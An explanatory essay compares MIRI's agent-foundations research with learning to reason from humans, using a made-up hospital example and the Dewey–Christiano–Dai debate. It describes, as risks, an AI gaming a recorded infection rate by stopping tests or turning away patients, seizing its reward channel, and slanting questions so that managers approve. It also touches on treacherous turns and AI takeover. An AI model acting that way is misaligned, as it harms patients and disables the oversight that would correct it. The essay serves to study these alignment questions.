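# Imitating human reasoning in place of a theory of correct reasoning

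## What is a theory of correct reasoning, and how could human example stand in for it?

A theory of correct reasoning is an explicit, principled account of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions. An agent is anything, such as a person or a computer program, that takes in information and acts on it to pursue a goal. Parts of such a theory already exist. Probability theory gives rules for changing a belief when evidence arrives, and decision theory gives rules for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. Both leave out many problems that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would face, such as how to reason about a world that includes the AI itself.

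The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent years trying to fill those gaps through a programme called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). MIRI's researchers believed that without such a theory, an advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe. Other researchers doubted that the theory was necessary. People reason tolerably well without a complete account of how they do it, and a machine might learn to do the same from their example.

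### What HRAD set out to formalise

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) compared developing a theory of correct reasoning to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess. Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the description it would be hard to justify any confidence in a practical chess program. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence and divided the work into four topics.

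Induction, or learning general facts from observations, becomes harder when the learner is part of what it is learning about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a man playing a video game with a robot in the world. The player sees a screen, presses buttons and could in principle hold every possible game in his head. The robot is smaller than its surroundings, so it cannot store a full model of them, and events around it can alter the circuits it uses to make predictions.

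Decision theory studies which available action is best, and the hard part is saying what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Suppose a program plays this game against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copy will make the same move, so if the program cooperates, the copy will too. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it agrees with the original only 98 per cent of the time.

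Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from facts one already has. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one input chute, two output chutes, and a complicated Rube Goldberg machine inside. A reasoner who knows exactly which machine is in the box may still not know which chute a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of every belief.

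The last topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge and concerns reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of planning a driving route through an unfamiliar city and trusting one's later self with the details. A machine that designs a more capable successor needs the same kind of trust, because if it could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The natural argument for trusting the successor is that it reasons as the machine does, and the machine's reasoning is sound. In formal logic, that argument leads to inconsistency for reasons close to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and MIRI found only partial solutions.

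### Where Solomonoff induction and AIXI fall short

Two idealised reasoners already existed when MIRI began. Ray Solomonoff's method of induction, from 1964, considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. The method predicts by taking a weighted vote of these programs. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also chooses actions. It considers the possible sequences of its own actions, works out the reward each program consistent with its observations would return, and weights those rewards in the same way. It then takes the first action of the course with the highest weighted reward.

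AIXI is an impressively complete definition of intelligence, and Demski and Garrabrant grant that, under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer can run it, and it is not part of the world it reasons about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair, which is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. They proved that for some sequences of actions the repaired predictor fails to settle on the right answer, even in a world that only echoes each action back. A standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning when the world is deterministic. It is not known whether the agent would ever choose those actions.

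Reflective AIXI, a more elaborate repair that came out of MIRI, has worked better. It gives the agent and its environment access to the same "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, so that the agent can model others like itself without contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with agents that predict their own behaviour along with everything else. Such an agent can cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma because it takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's. The theory still describes reasoners with unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the serious limitation of reflective AIXI.

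Another fault, more important for safety, is that AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent which excels at maximising such a reward would probably seize control of its observation channel instead of changing the state of affairs that the reward was supposed to track.

### The hospital's recorded infection rate

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to lower its recorded infection rate, the share of patients who test positive for an infection they caught on the wards. The hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. Fifty catch an infection on the wards and tests detect 40 of them, so the recorded rate is 4 per cent. These figures and the results of the AI's options are made up.

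| Plan | Patients admitted | Real infections | Infections found | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Improve hygiene | 1,000 | 35 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Turn away the 200 sickest | 800 | 20 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Stop testing | 1,000 | 50 or more | 0 | 0% |

Ordinary plans improve hygiene through hand-washing, cleaner equipment, and quicker isolation of infectious patients. Stopping the tests or turning away the sick is a *dangerous plan*, meaning a plan that scores well on the stated goal but would cause severe harm if anyone carried it out. Untested patients would go untreated and infect others, and the 200 people turned away may die elsewhere, where their deaths would not be counted.

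A pure maximiser considers every plan open to it, predicts the recorded infection rate under each, and picks the plan with the lowest. On these figures, that plan is to stop testing. The maximiser needs no ill will to choose it and makes no mistake in its reasoning, since a hospital that doesn't test records no infections. More intelligence would not help, because a stronger search finds more ways to lower the recorded rate without preventing infections. Such plans tend to score best, since hygiene can lower the rate only so far, while stopping tests brings it to zero.

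Among the plans that hospital managers normally consider, a lower recorded rate does go with fewer infections, so it seemed a sensible target. Demski and Garrabrant call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A statistical link between a measure and what it stands for tends to break when someone optimizes hard for the measure. Soares and Fallenstein describe a physical example from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

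The hospital could add a rule against cutting tests, but the highest-scoring option might then be to use a less sensitive test or to send patients home before symptoms appear. Soares and Fallenstein expected the same problem with penalties for deceiving the operators, which would reward an agent for finding conduct just outside the technical definition of deception.

A theory of correct reasoning would not fix this by itself, because an agent that reasons flawlessly towards the wrong goal still empties the record. Soares and Fallenstein treat the choice of goals as a separate problem. They wanted HRAD to produce an agent that designers could reliably aim at some goal in the world. To aim the hospital's AI at infections rather than database entries, somebody has to identify "infected patient" within the machine's model of the world, a step that AIXI does not include.

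### The case for needing a theory

*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) reconstructs MIRI's case for the urgency of its programme. Daniel Dewey, who then led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, arrived at this version after he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours on conversation and drafting. The case has three premises. First, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some level of capability people will often be unable to step in and correct it. Second, designers who have no satisfying description of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes. Third, even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to end in catastrophe. If all three hold, the safe approach is to develop that description first.

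The mistake in the hospital example is the single word "recorded". With today's software, an auditor would notice the missing tests and someone would switch the program off. Dewey's opening premise rules out that remedy, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on that premise.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied beneath Dewey's post that this was a decent summary, but he softened the premise about small mistakes. He meant choices that look small early in a design but make the finished system extremely hard to align with what its operators intend. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. Soares did not think the code had to be free of bugs. He thought a serious flaw would most likely result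 in a system that did not work, and could also result in one so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it.

That exchange left it unclear how the theory would actually help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four arguments in circulation:

- *Incidental utility* is the modest claim that HRAD research teaches something useful about safety, whatever else researchers do. Wei Dai, for example, has defended work on decision theory as a way of understanding how flawed decision procedures could make an AI fail.
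- *Deconfusion* is the claim that people are still too confused about concepts such as agency and counterfactuals to make an advanced AI safe, and that clearing up the confusion is a precondition even if no exact theory comes of it. MIRI's staff mostly argued this way. Their analogy was an attempt to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.
- *Precise specification* asks for a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up, with its designers understanding how it reasons. Abram Demski of MIRI thought this possible.
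- *Prediction* asks for a theory that would foretell roughly how any agent will behave, including one that somebody else trained by opaque methods. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for HRAD on this ground, though critics often assumed it. The researcher John Wentworth did endorse it.

All of these arguments except incidental utility depend on HRAD being indispensable, so they fail if another method can do the job. Rice and Manheim also record objections that don't depend on there being a substitute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that theories of rationality will remain too imprecise to support further layers of theory or engineering. Paul Christiano, whose proposals for learning from people influenced Dewey, suspected that good reasoning is "messy" in its details, in which case no tidy set of axioms will capture it.

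Dewey himself was doubtful. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He gave mature HRAD work about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if little other alignment research took place, and halved that to 10 per cent after allowing for the alternatives, above all the prospect of learning from humans. These figures are one informed person's guesses, and he expected parts of his analysis to prove mistaken. MIRI has since stopped working in this field. In a 2024 strategy update it put policy and communications first, and Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that it had closed its agent-foundations team.

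### How machines learn from people

The substitutes for a theory rely on machine learning, in which designers adjust a program's internal numbers until it does well on examples, instead of writing its rules of behaviour themselves. *Imitation learning* means training a system to produce what a human demonstrator would produce in the same situation. For the hospital, the examples might be thousands of past infection reports, each paired with the plan that an infection-control manager wrote in response. For each example, training adjusts the system's numbers slightly to make it more likely to produce the manager's plan.

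*Pretraining*, the first stage in building a language model, applies the same procedure to a very large amount of mostly human-written text. The situation is the text so far, and the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A model that does this well can continue a manager's memo much as a manager might.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries things, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, whether or not a human would behave that way. If the score is the recorded infection rate, training gradually pushes the system towards the behaviour of the pure maximiser. Developers now commonly use both methods in turn. Meulemans and colleagues credit the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning with large gains in mathematics and programming, and describe the move beyond imitating human data as a major frontier.

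All of this learning is vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later faces. The hospital's AI may have learned from ordinary winters and then face a drug-resistant fungus that no manager in its records saw. Or the hospital may give it control over admissions across a whole region. No demonstrator had that power, so no example shows how a sensible person would use it.

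### Three substitutes for a theory

The most direct substitute is to copy people. A system can copy outputs, learning which plans managers write but nothing explicit about why. It can also copy the reasoning itself, which Dewey calls "learning to reason from humans". Designers train the steps of the system's thinking, as well as its final answers, to match human examples or win human approval. For example, a manager who sees the recorded rate fall may check whether the number of tests fell too. A system that has learned this step, and not just the finished plan, might make the same check on a proposal that no manager ever wrote. Dewey hoped that such a system could reach a disastrous decision only through a chain of steps that people endorse.

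A system that imitates people can copy their behaviour, or their thinking to the extent that they can write it down. Imitation doesn't settle whose behaviour to copy, how close the copy has to be, or what the system should do in situations the examples don't cover. It also doesn't explain why the demonstrator's reasoning is good, when it is.

A copy is meant to be about as good as its demonstrators, but the hospital may want something better. A *quantilizer* uses people as a source of candidate plans. It starts from a base distribution, the probabilities with which a human, or a model of one, would produce each possible plan. It ranks the plans by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a model of hospital managers writes 1,000 equally likely plans, three of which would stop the testing, and q is one tenth. A maximiser would choose one of those three. The quantilizer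 picks at random from the best 100, which include all three, so its chance of stopping the tests is 3 per cent. The method relies on people's sense of which plans are worth proposing. Someone still has to decide who supplies the base distribution and how large q should be, and any flaws in the score still affect the ranking.

*Idealised deliberation* relies on what people would conclude with more time, knowledge, help or copies of themselves, rather than on what they actually do. One version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same person, each of whom has the same kind of help. The hospital's manager might ask one copy how each plan would change the number of tests, ask another who would lose treatment, and then weigh the answers. Nobody can actually carry out this process, so an AI would have to estimate its outcome.

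The method relies on people's own standards for improving their opinions, and its results depend heavily on which person starts, how long the process runs, and which kinds of help inform judgment and which distort it. An older, related proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought further. Replying to comments on Dewey's post, Christiano said that people had publicly disputed whether his own concrete definitions of deliberation capture human values. He thought coherent extrapolated volition had escaped such criticism because it was too vague to attack in the same way. He added that the reliability problems of machine learning have close counterparts in Solomonoff induction, so MIRI's programme would have to solve them as well.

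## Why might human-like reasoning avoid dangerous plans?

Dewey made the fullest argument for learning to reason from humans in one section of *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. In 2017, machine learning systems mostly learned how to make decisions as a by-product of learning something else, such as how to earn a reward or reproduce a person's actions. Dewey wanted designers to train the reasoning itself. He thought that if they could become confident this training had worked, they could also become confident that the system was aligned, meaning that it would do what its operators intend.

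Dewey's argument starts from the hope that such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people endorse, and it works only if such series of steps are rare. Dewey added that the system would not look for edge cases unless human reasoning endorses looking for them. Edge cases here are extreme options, like stopping the hospital's tests, that do well on a measure without serving its purpose. Hospital managers seldom search for such options.

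Researchers know how to formalise only part of what people use to make decisions, such as the rules of probability. The rest includes rules of thumb and sanity checks, which help people act sensibly when they don't know which theory of belief or choice is correct, and judgments about which consequences are good, bad or of uncertain value. Under HRAD, researchers would have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. A system trained on human reasoning could pick up safeguards that no researcher had thought to write down, so Dewey expected it to cope better with unforeseen problems.

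Finally, a system that is unsure can stop and ask. Dewey wanted it to consult people more closely, and act more cautiously, whenever it met an unfamiliar situation, doubted that people would approve of its reasoning, had little confidence in its predictions, or was considering something that could do significant harm. The system has to recognise its own uncertainty, which is difficult, and it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

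### The hospital's AI reasons like a manager

Suppose the hospital trains an AI on its managers' working notes as well as their finished plans, and then asks it to lower the recorded infection rate. Using the made-up figures from before, its reasoning might run like this:

1. Tests found 40 infections among 1,000 patients, which makes 4 per cent. The rate can fall because fewer patients catch infections, because tests find fewer of them, or because different patients come in.
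2. Testing less would bring the rate down without helping anyone. The managers' notes treat a drop in testing as a warning sign, so the AI abandons this route.
3. Turning away the 200 sickest patients would bring the rate down to 2 per cent. But the hospital exists to treat sick people, so this route goes too.
4. Better hygiene would cut real infections from 50 to 35 and recorded ones from 40 to 28. Tests catch 80 per cent of infections in both cases, so the fall in the record reflects a real fall.
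5. One part of the hygiene plan would close a ward for a week of deep cleaning. Nothing in the notes covers a closure that long, so the AI asks a manager before going further.

The resulting recorded rate is 2.8 per cent, worse than the pure maximiser's zero. The AI accepted the worse score because it had learned a rule of thumb about falling test numbers, a judgment about what hospitals are for, and a habit of comparing the record with reality. None of these was in its goal. An engineer could have programmed any of them by hand, but only after thinking of it.

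### How acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable plan

If the premises of a mathematical proof are true and each step is valid, the conclusion is true, however many steps there are. But a plan isn't guaranteed to be safe just because people endorse each step of the reasoning behind it. The hospital can reach both of its dangerous plans through steps that a sensible person might accept.

An AI could argue for the plan to turn away the 200 sickest patients without mentioning the treatment that they can get only in hospital. On the made-up figures, the plan removes 30 of the 50 real infections, so these patients have a 15 per cent chance of catching something on the wards, against 2.5 per cent for everyone else. The AI could reason that they run by far the highest risk, that people at high risk should avoid exposure where they can, that these patients would avoid it at home, and that the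 hospital should therefore send them home. A doctor might agree with each of the first three statements.

The plan to stop testing can come in small steps. Suppose the hospital has ten wards, and on each ward five patients a month catch an infection and tests find four. The AI proposes suspending routine testing on one ward to give the nurses there more time for patients. Four of the 40 infections that tests find across the hospital each month will now go unnoticed, and a hard-pressed manager may well agree. The recorded infection rate falls from 4 to 3.6 per cent. The next month, the AI makes the same case for another ward. Each proposal seems tolerable compared with the month before, but after ten months nobody is testing at all.

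Chance errors also build up. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that reviewers miss, and the flaws are independent, a plan of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Not every such flaw would make the plan dangerous.

Checking the whole plan catches problems that checking each step can't. Someone who asks what will happen to the 200 patients sent home will notice the missing treatment. Someone who compares this month's test numbers with those of a year ago, instead of last month's, will notice that the tests are disappearing. Dewey's proposal already includes some of this checking, because he wanted human endorsement to cover decisions and their short-term and long-term consequences as well as the reasoning behind them. The two hospital plans are therefore a much weaker objection to the system he proposed than to one that checks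 only its steps.

But a check on the whole plan works only if the person checking, or the system's model of that person, can understand the whole plan. This is easy for a plan covering ten wards. For a plan with thousands of steps across a region's hospitals, a reviewer would have to rely on a summary, and the reasoning used to write the summary can also leave something out. Endorsing each step and reviewing the final plan give good reason to expect fewer dangerous plans, but they can't guarantee that none will get through.

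### How exact the copy has to be

Any copy of human reasoning will contain errors. Dewey wrote that he would be much more sceptical if the system had to imitate human judgment perfectly, and he quoted Christiano's reason for thinking that it doesn't: "The 'right' behavior is surrounded by a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors." Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that users would not approve of being killed. An AI whose picture of human preferences is only roughly right will still ask the user what to do and will not manipulate the answer. Christiano expected this to lead it to the right behaviour eventually.

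So he claimed both that the target is wide and that a system that lands anywhere inside it will drift towards the centre. The drift matters more. Suppose the hospital's AI cares twice as much as it should about clean floors. It proposes too much mopping, a manager objects, and it learns from the objection. Now suppose it has nearly everything right but has learned to word its questions so that managers say yes. The slanted questions disable the process that would have corrected all its other errors, even though they might look like a smaller error than caring too much about floors.

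Soares used the C programming language to illustrate how an early design choice can look small and still cause serious problems. People training a learned reasoner make choices of this kind too, such as whether to reward sound reasoning or reasoning that reads well. Soares argued for settling such matters early because he expected that methods for directing a system's thinking at the right problems, and in the desired way, would be particularly hard to build late in development.

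Dewey's partial answer was that if a missing theory leaves AI exposed to many unforeseen problems, some will probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers watching for them can turn to theory then. He granted that the warnings might be too rare, too late or too hard to interpret. He was also fairly sure that early systems would not reveal what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls treacherous turns, failures that appear only once a system has broad and powerful abilities. The C example raises another difficulty for this answer. Programmers have long known about the flaw, but it kept causing security holes because so much software already depended on it.

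Christiano has since defended the wide target in another way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, he responded to the argument that safe AI must be hard to build because safe programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. He answered that programs that do people's taxes are also a tiny fraction, yet people manage to select those. The comparison holds only if developers can tell a good result from a bad one. A taxpayer can check a return against the rules, but Christiano conceded that people might have no way to test whether an AI did the right thing, or to tell a well-behaved AI from one that only seemed so. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, and warned that all his numbers were "very made up".

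### What Dewey's percentages measure

Dewey gave several probabilities in his essay, and they are easy to confuse because they concern different questions. He put question marks after two of them.

| Credence | The claim it belongs to |
|---|---|
| 25%? | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI systems |
| About 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first becomes possible, if relatively little other alignment research took place |
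| 75%? | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising than HRAD |
| About 10% | Mature HRAD would significantly help, once the other research is taken into account |

The 75 per cent is a comparison between research programmes, not the probability that a system trained on human reasoning would be safe. A method can be more promising than its rival and still fail. Dewey said he had high credence that something in this general area would work, but he gave no figure for this. He thought the 10 per cent should guide decisions, and it was high enough that he wanted some HRAD work to continue.

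He gave three reasons for not going above 75 per cent. First, an aligned system much more powerful than a human may be significantly harder to build from learned rules of reasoning than from formally specified ones, and very little research had addressed the question. Second, some parts of HRAD may turn out to be necessary for reliability, such as a theory of logical uncertainty or a "benign universal prior", a way of weighing hypotheses that stays trustworthy even if other intelligent agents are simulating the AI. He thought it unlikely that these parts would be necessary, but saw this as the main way learning from humans might come to depend on MIRI's work. Third, there might be "unknown unknowns", because his arguments were "pretty loose" and few people had worked on the topic.

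In comments on the essay, the independent thinker Wei Dai thought it was too early to make the comparison. He called Christiano's approach one of the most promising, but estimated that it had received at least ten times less online discussion than MIRI's. Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer critics. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had looked into the approach without publishing their objections. Dai worried that each had found a different flaw and decided that one flaw was not so bad, without knowing how many other flaws there were. He also noted that Christiano's notes seemed to rate parts of the approach as harder at the end of 2016 than in March.

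Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise usefully because they were more concrete, and he was already writing code that people could examine. Another commenter observed that the shortage of discussion affected both sides of the argument, since Christiano had also spent far fewer words than MIRI on persuading people. Dewey agreed, and said he found the reasons for Christiano's approach more solid even though only Christiano was giving them. That is a fair reply about the quality of the arguments on each side, but it doesn't address Dai's point about objections that nobody had yet written down.

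### Whether people are safe only because they are limited

One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, questioned whether human reasoning is what makes humans safe. People may be relatively safe because they have limited computing power and data, not because of how they think. If so, copying human reasoning without those limits would not make a machine safe.

The hospital example shows how this could happen. Suppose one in every 10,000 ideas a manager might have for lowering the infection rate is harmful but would pass all of the manager's own checks. A manager who considers 20 ideas has about a 0.2 per cent chance of coming across one of these harmful ideas. A machine that thinks the same way but considers a million ideas will come across about 100 of them, and if it then picks the idea with the lowest recorded infection rate, it may well pick a harmful one. Both think of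 some options, discard the bad ones and pick the best, but this was safe for the manager largely because the manager considered only 20 ideas.

An AI that imitates human reasoning would not necessarily have human limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives several reasons why training on human behaviour might produce abilities beyond those of humans. Developers train AI systems on the writing of almost everybody, not just one person. The systems can use software tools and run searches faster than any human can, as AlphaGo did when playing Go. People working together have to communicate through speech and writing, which are slow. An AI could also make copies of itself. On this view, a system could be no wiser than a person at any single step and still become far more capable than one.

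The objection also weakens an argument for the safety of imitators in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which also responds to six counterarguments. Cohen and Hutter reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, while an advanced imitator should be a good one. But nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so the historical record can't show how many people would take control if they could. The claim about extinction is stronger because it depends on what people want, and hardly anyone wants their family and friends to die. It doesn't rule out lesser harms, though, such as a hospital that stops testing.

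Two answers accept the objection and give up some power for some safety, at least for a time. One is to keep the limits on purpose. *Cognitive Emulation*, a later proposal in the same spirit as Dewey's, calls for systems that are as safe as humans for the same reasons, and that developers understand well enough to keep their abilities within a human range. The commenter who raised the objection suggested the other answer and thought it made the objection weaker than it seems. A system of modest ability that uses learned reasoning might help researchers with AI safety problems, including HRAD's, before anyone had to trust a much stronger system.

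### Training each successor from a slower predecessor

Christiano hoped to avoid that tradeoff. A different commenter had suggested that learning from humans would leave an AI "human-limited", because the approval of actual people would eventually stop being a useful guide. Christiano replied that a human can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do that in milliseconds. If a task takes ten milliseconds, an AI can do 360,000 of them in an hour, so each generation can draw on far more thinking than the last. Christiano hoped this would produce a sequence of well-behaved AIs, each significantly smarter than its predecessor, that would still reason in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

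This is also a reply to the limited-resources objection. Designers would extend the hospital manager's habits gradually, with a trusted system supplying the example to imitate at every stage, rather than simply run those habits a million times faster. The manager's rule about falling test numbers could develop along with the search for options, so a system that considers a million ideas would also be better at rejecting the bad ones.

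The machine-learning commenter suspected that errors would compound in such a process. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of losing an important check, such as comparing infections with tests, and no later generation recovers it, the chance that the check is gone after 30 generations is about 45 per cent. The danger is much smaller if later generations can notice the loss and repair it. Christiano's picture of the crater implies that they usually will, because a system in the right neighbourhood keeps asking and improving. Experiments could measure whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next, but nobody in the exchange offered any measurements.

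The commenter who thought human limits would constrain the approach also doubted that it could bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, as mathematics might. Dewey replied that every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of the certainty of a proof. On human limits, he hoped people would approve of basing certain decisions on what they would want if they knew more, as long as an AI could predict this with high confidence and the decision did not risk locking the world into a poor future. An AI trained on those people's reasoning could then come to the same view.

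### Competing with systems that ignore human approval

A safe reasoner will not prevent a catastrophe if a more dangerous one outperforms it and everyone uses that one instead. Dai pressed this point hardest. An AI whose overseer disapproves of some powerful but risky techniques has to compete with systems whose overseers don't care, or which have no overseer. Suppose a health authority paid hospitals according to their recorded infection rates. The hospital with the careful AI would report 2.8 per cent, and a rival that had stopped testing would report zero. The careful hospital would lose the money, although its patients would be better off.

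*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) credits pure imitation with many of the safety benefits of relying on humans, but finds no reason to believe that a purely imitative model would exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a higher forecast, which includes the advantages a system gets from tools, speed and numbers. If the lower forecast is right, imitators will be easier to keep safe but also easier to outperform. One compromise is to let a system pursue rewards while keeping it close to a learned model of trusted behaviour, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this can also fail.

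Christiano told Dai that he would prefer aligned systems to be competitive with unaligned ones, rather than rely on a single dominant power to keep them in check. He did not consider this a strict requirement, and he asked critics to hold both research programmes to the same goal when comparing their difficulty. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he still cared more than MIRI did about matching unaligned AI, while MIRI was more willing to settle for a system with very narrow abilities.

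Dai saw a possible advantage for HRAD, since a good theory might draw mainstream researchers away from opaque designs. Such designs are hard to compete with safely because nobody understands how they work and copying them blindly is risky. One commenter replied that both HRAD and Christiano's approach were very unlikely to produce a safe system that performs about as well as an unsafe one. He or she expected large trade-offs between safety and performance to persist, so a careful developer could compete only by staying ahead. The commenter who had raised the limited-resources objection thought both approaches suffered from the problem, and so considered global coordination crucial.

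## Which human errors does an imitator copy?

Dewey hoped that a system trained on human reasoning would pick up safeguards that no researcher had written down. It can pick up mistakes in the same way, because imitation learning scores a system on how well it predicts people, whether or not those people were right.

The usual score is cross-entropy loss. The system gives each possible response a probability before the person's actual response is revealed. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response, so the loss is larger when the response was less expected. If people give response *y* with probability *p(y)* and the system predicts it with probability *q(y)*, the average loss is −Σ *p(y)* log *q(y)*, summed over all responses. This average is lowest when *q* equals *p* for every response, so a perfect copy makes each mistake exactly as often as people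 do.

Suppose hospital managers forecast how long a deep clean will close a ward. Seventy per cent say 7 days, 30 per cent say 11, and the clean takes 11. A system that reproduces this split has an average loss of 0.61 in predicting their forecasts, using natural logarithms. A system that gives the correct answer, 11 days, a probability of 90 per cent has an average loss of 1.64. Training on the forecasts will therefore push the second system away from the correct answer and towards the managers' split. Collecting more forecasts would only make the copy of that split more exact.

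The same reasoning limits what a system can gain by copying several people at once. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an idealised learner with unlimited data, trained on questions that are each answered by a randomly chosen expert. This learner reaches the lowest loss by averaging the experts' probabilities, and the paper proves that the average can't do better overall than the best expert. Real systems only approximate this average, so they fail to copy some human errors and can add errors of their own.

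### Errors that matter for risky plans

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer phoned the students and asked them to predict, as accurately as they could, when they would hand in their theses. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and 29.7 per cent finished by the date they had given. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later, so they understate the delay. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites similar findings for many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

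The survey also measures *overconfidence*, or being more certain than one's record justifies. The interviewer asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of them finished even by the date they gave. Dewey wanted a system to stop and ask when it was unsure, but a system that has learned people's idea of the worst case will underestimate the risks and be too confident to ask.

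*Neglect of scale* means judging a harm without giving enough weight to how many people suffer it. A manager may be alarmed when one ward stops testing, and only slightly more alarmed when forty hospitals do. Most managers never make a decision about forty hospitals, so the error does limited damage. An AI that copied the error would do much more damage if it had authority over a whole region.

*Omission bias* is a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. It could protect the hospital's patients from one dangerous plan but expose them to the other. A manager with this bias would be reluctant to turn away the 200 sickest patients, because that means acting against them, but might let the contract for test kits run out, which requires no action.

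### Which errors a majority vote removes

Imitators usually learn from many people, and a group can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose 101 judges each decide whether a plan is safe, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. On average about 61 judges get the answer right, and a majority needs only 51, so it takes an unusually large number of errors to produce a wrong verdict.

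If all 101 judges share one bias that decides their answers, they all give the same answer, so the majority is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Adding another thousand judges with the same bias wouldn't make the majority more accurate.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose each judge is right 65 per cent of the time on four-fifths of plans. The remaining fifth involve very large numbers of patients, and there each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, because they all neglect scale. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote is right about 80 per cent of the time overall, and about 99.9 per cent of the time on the ordinary plans. But on the very large plans, which could do the most harm, it is right only about 2 per cent of the time, much worse than a judge picked at random, who would be right 40 per cent of the time.

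Averaging the Waterloo students' forecasts doesn't remove the error either. Most of the forecasts were too short, so their average was still 21.6 days too short.

A language model can take something like a majority vote through its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it gives less probable responses. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each response with its learned probability. Close to zero, it almost always gives the most probable one. A low temperature helps if most people are right. In the deep clean example, 70 per cent of managers are wrong, so a model that imitates them gives the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost every time at a temperature close to zero.

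### Chess models that outplayed the people they copied

Zhang and colleagues tested the benefits of voting on chess. They took about a billion human games from lichess.org and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models were small, with 50 million parameters each, and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being shown a board or told the rules. Zhang and colleagues then played each model at different temperatures against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to levels whose ratings they had measured.

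At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, higher than any player they learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the best players it learned from, as the proof about averages predicts.

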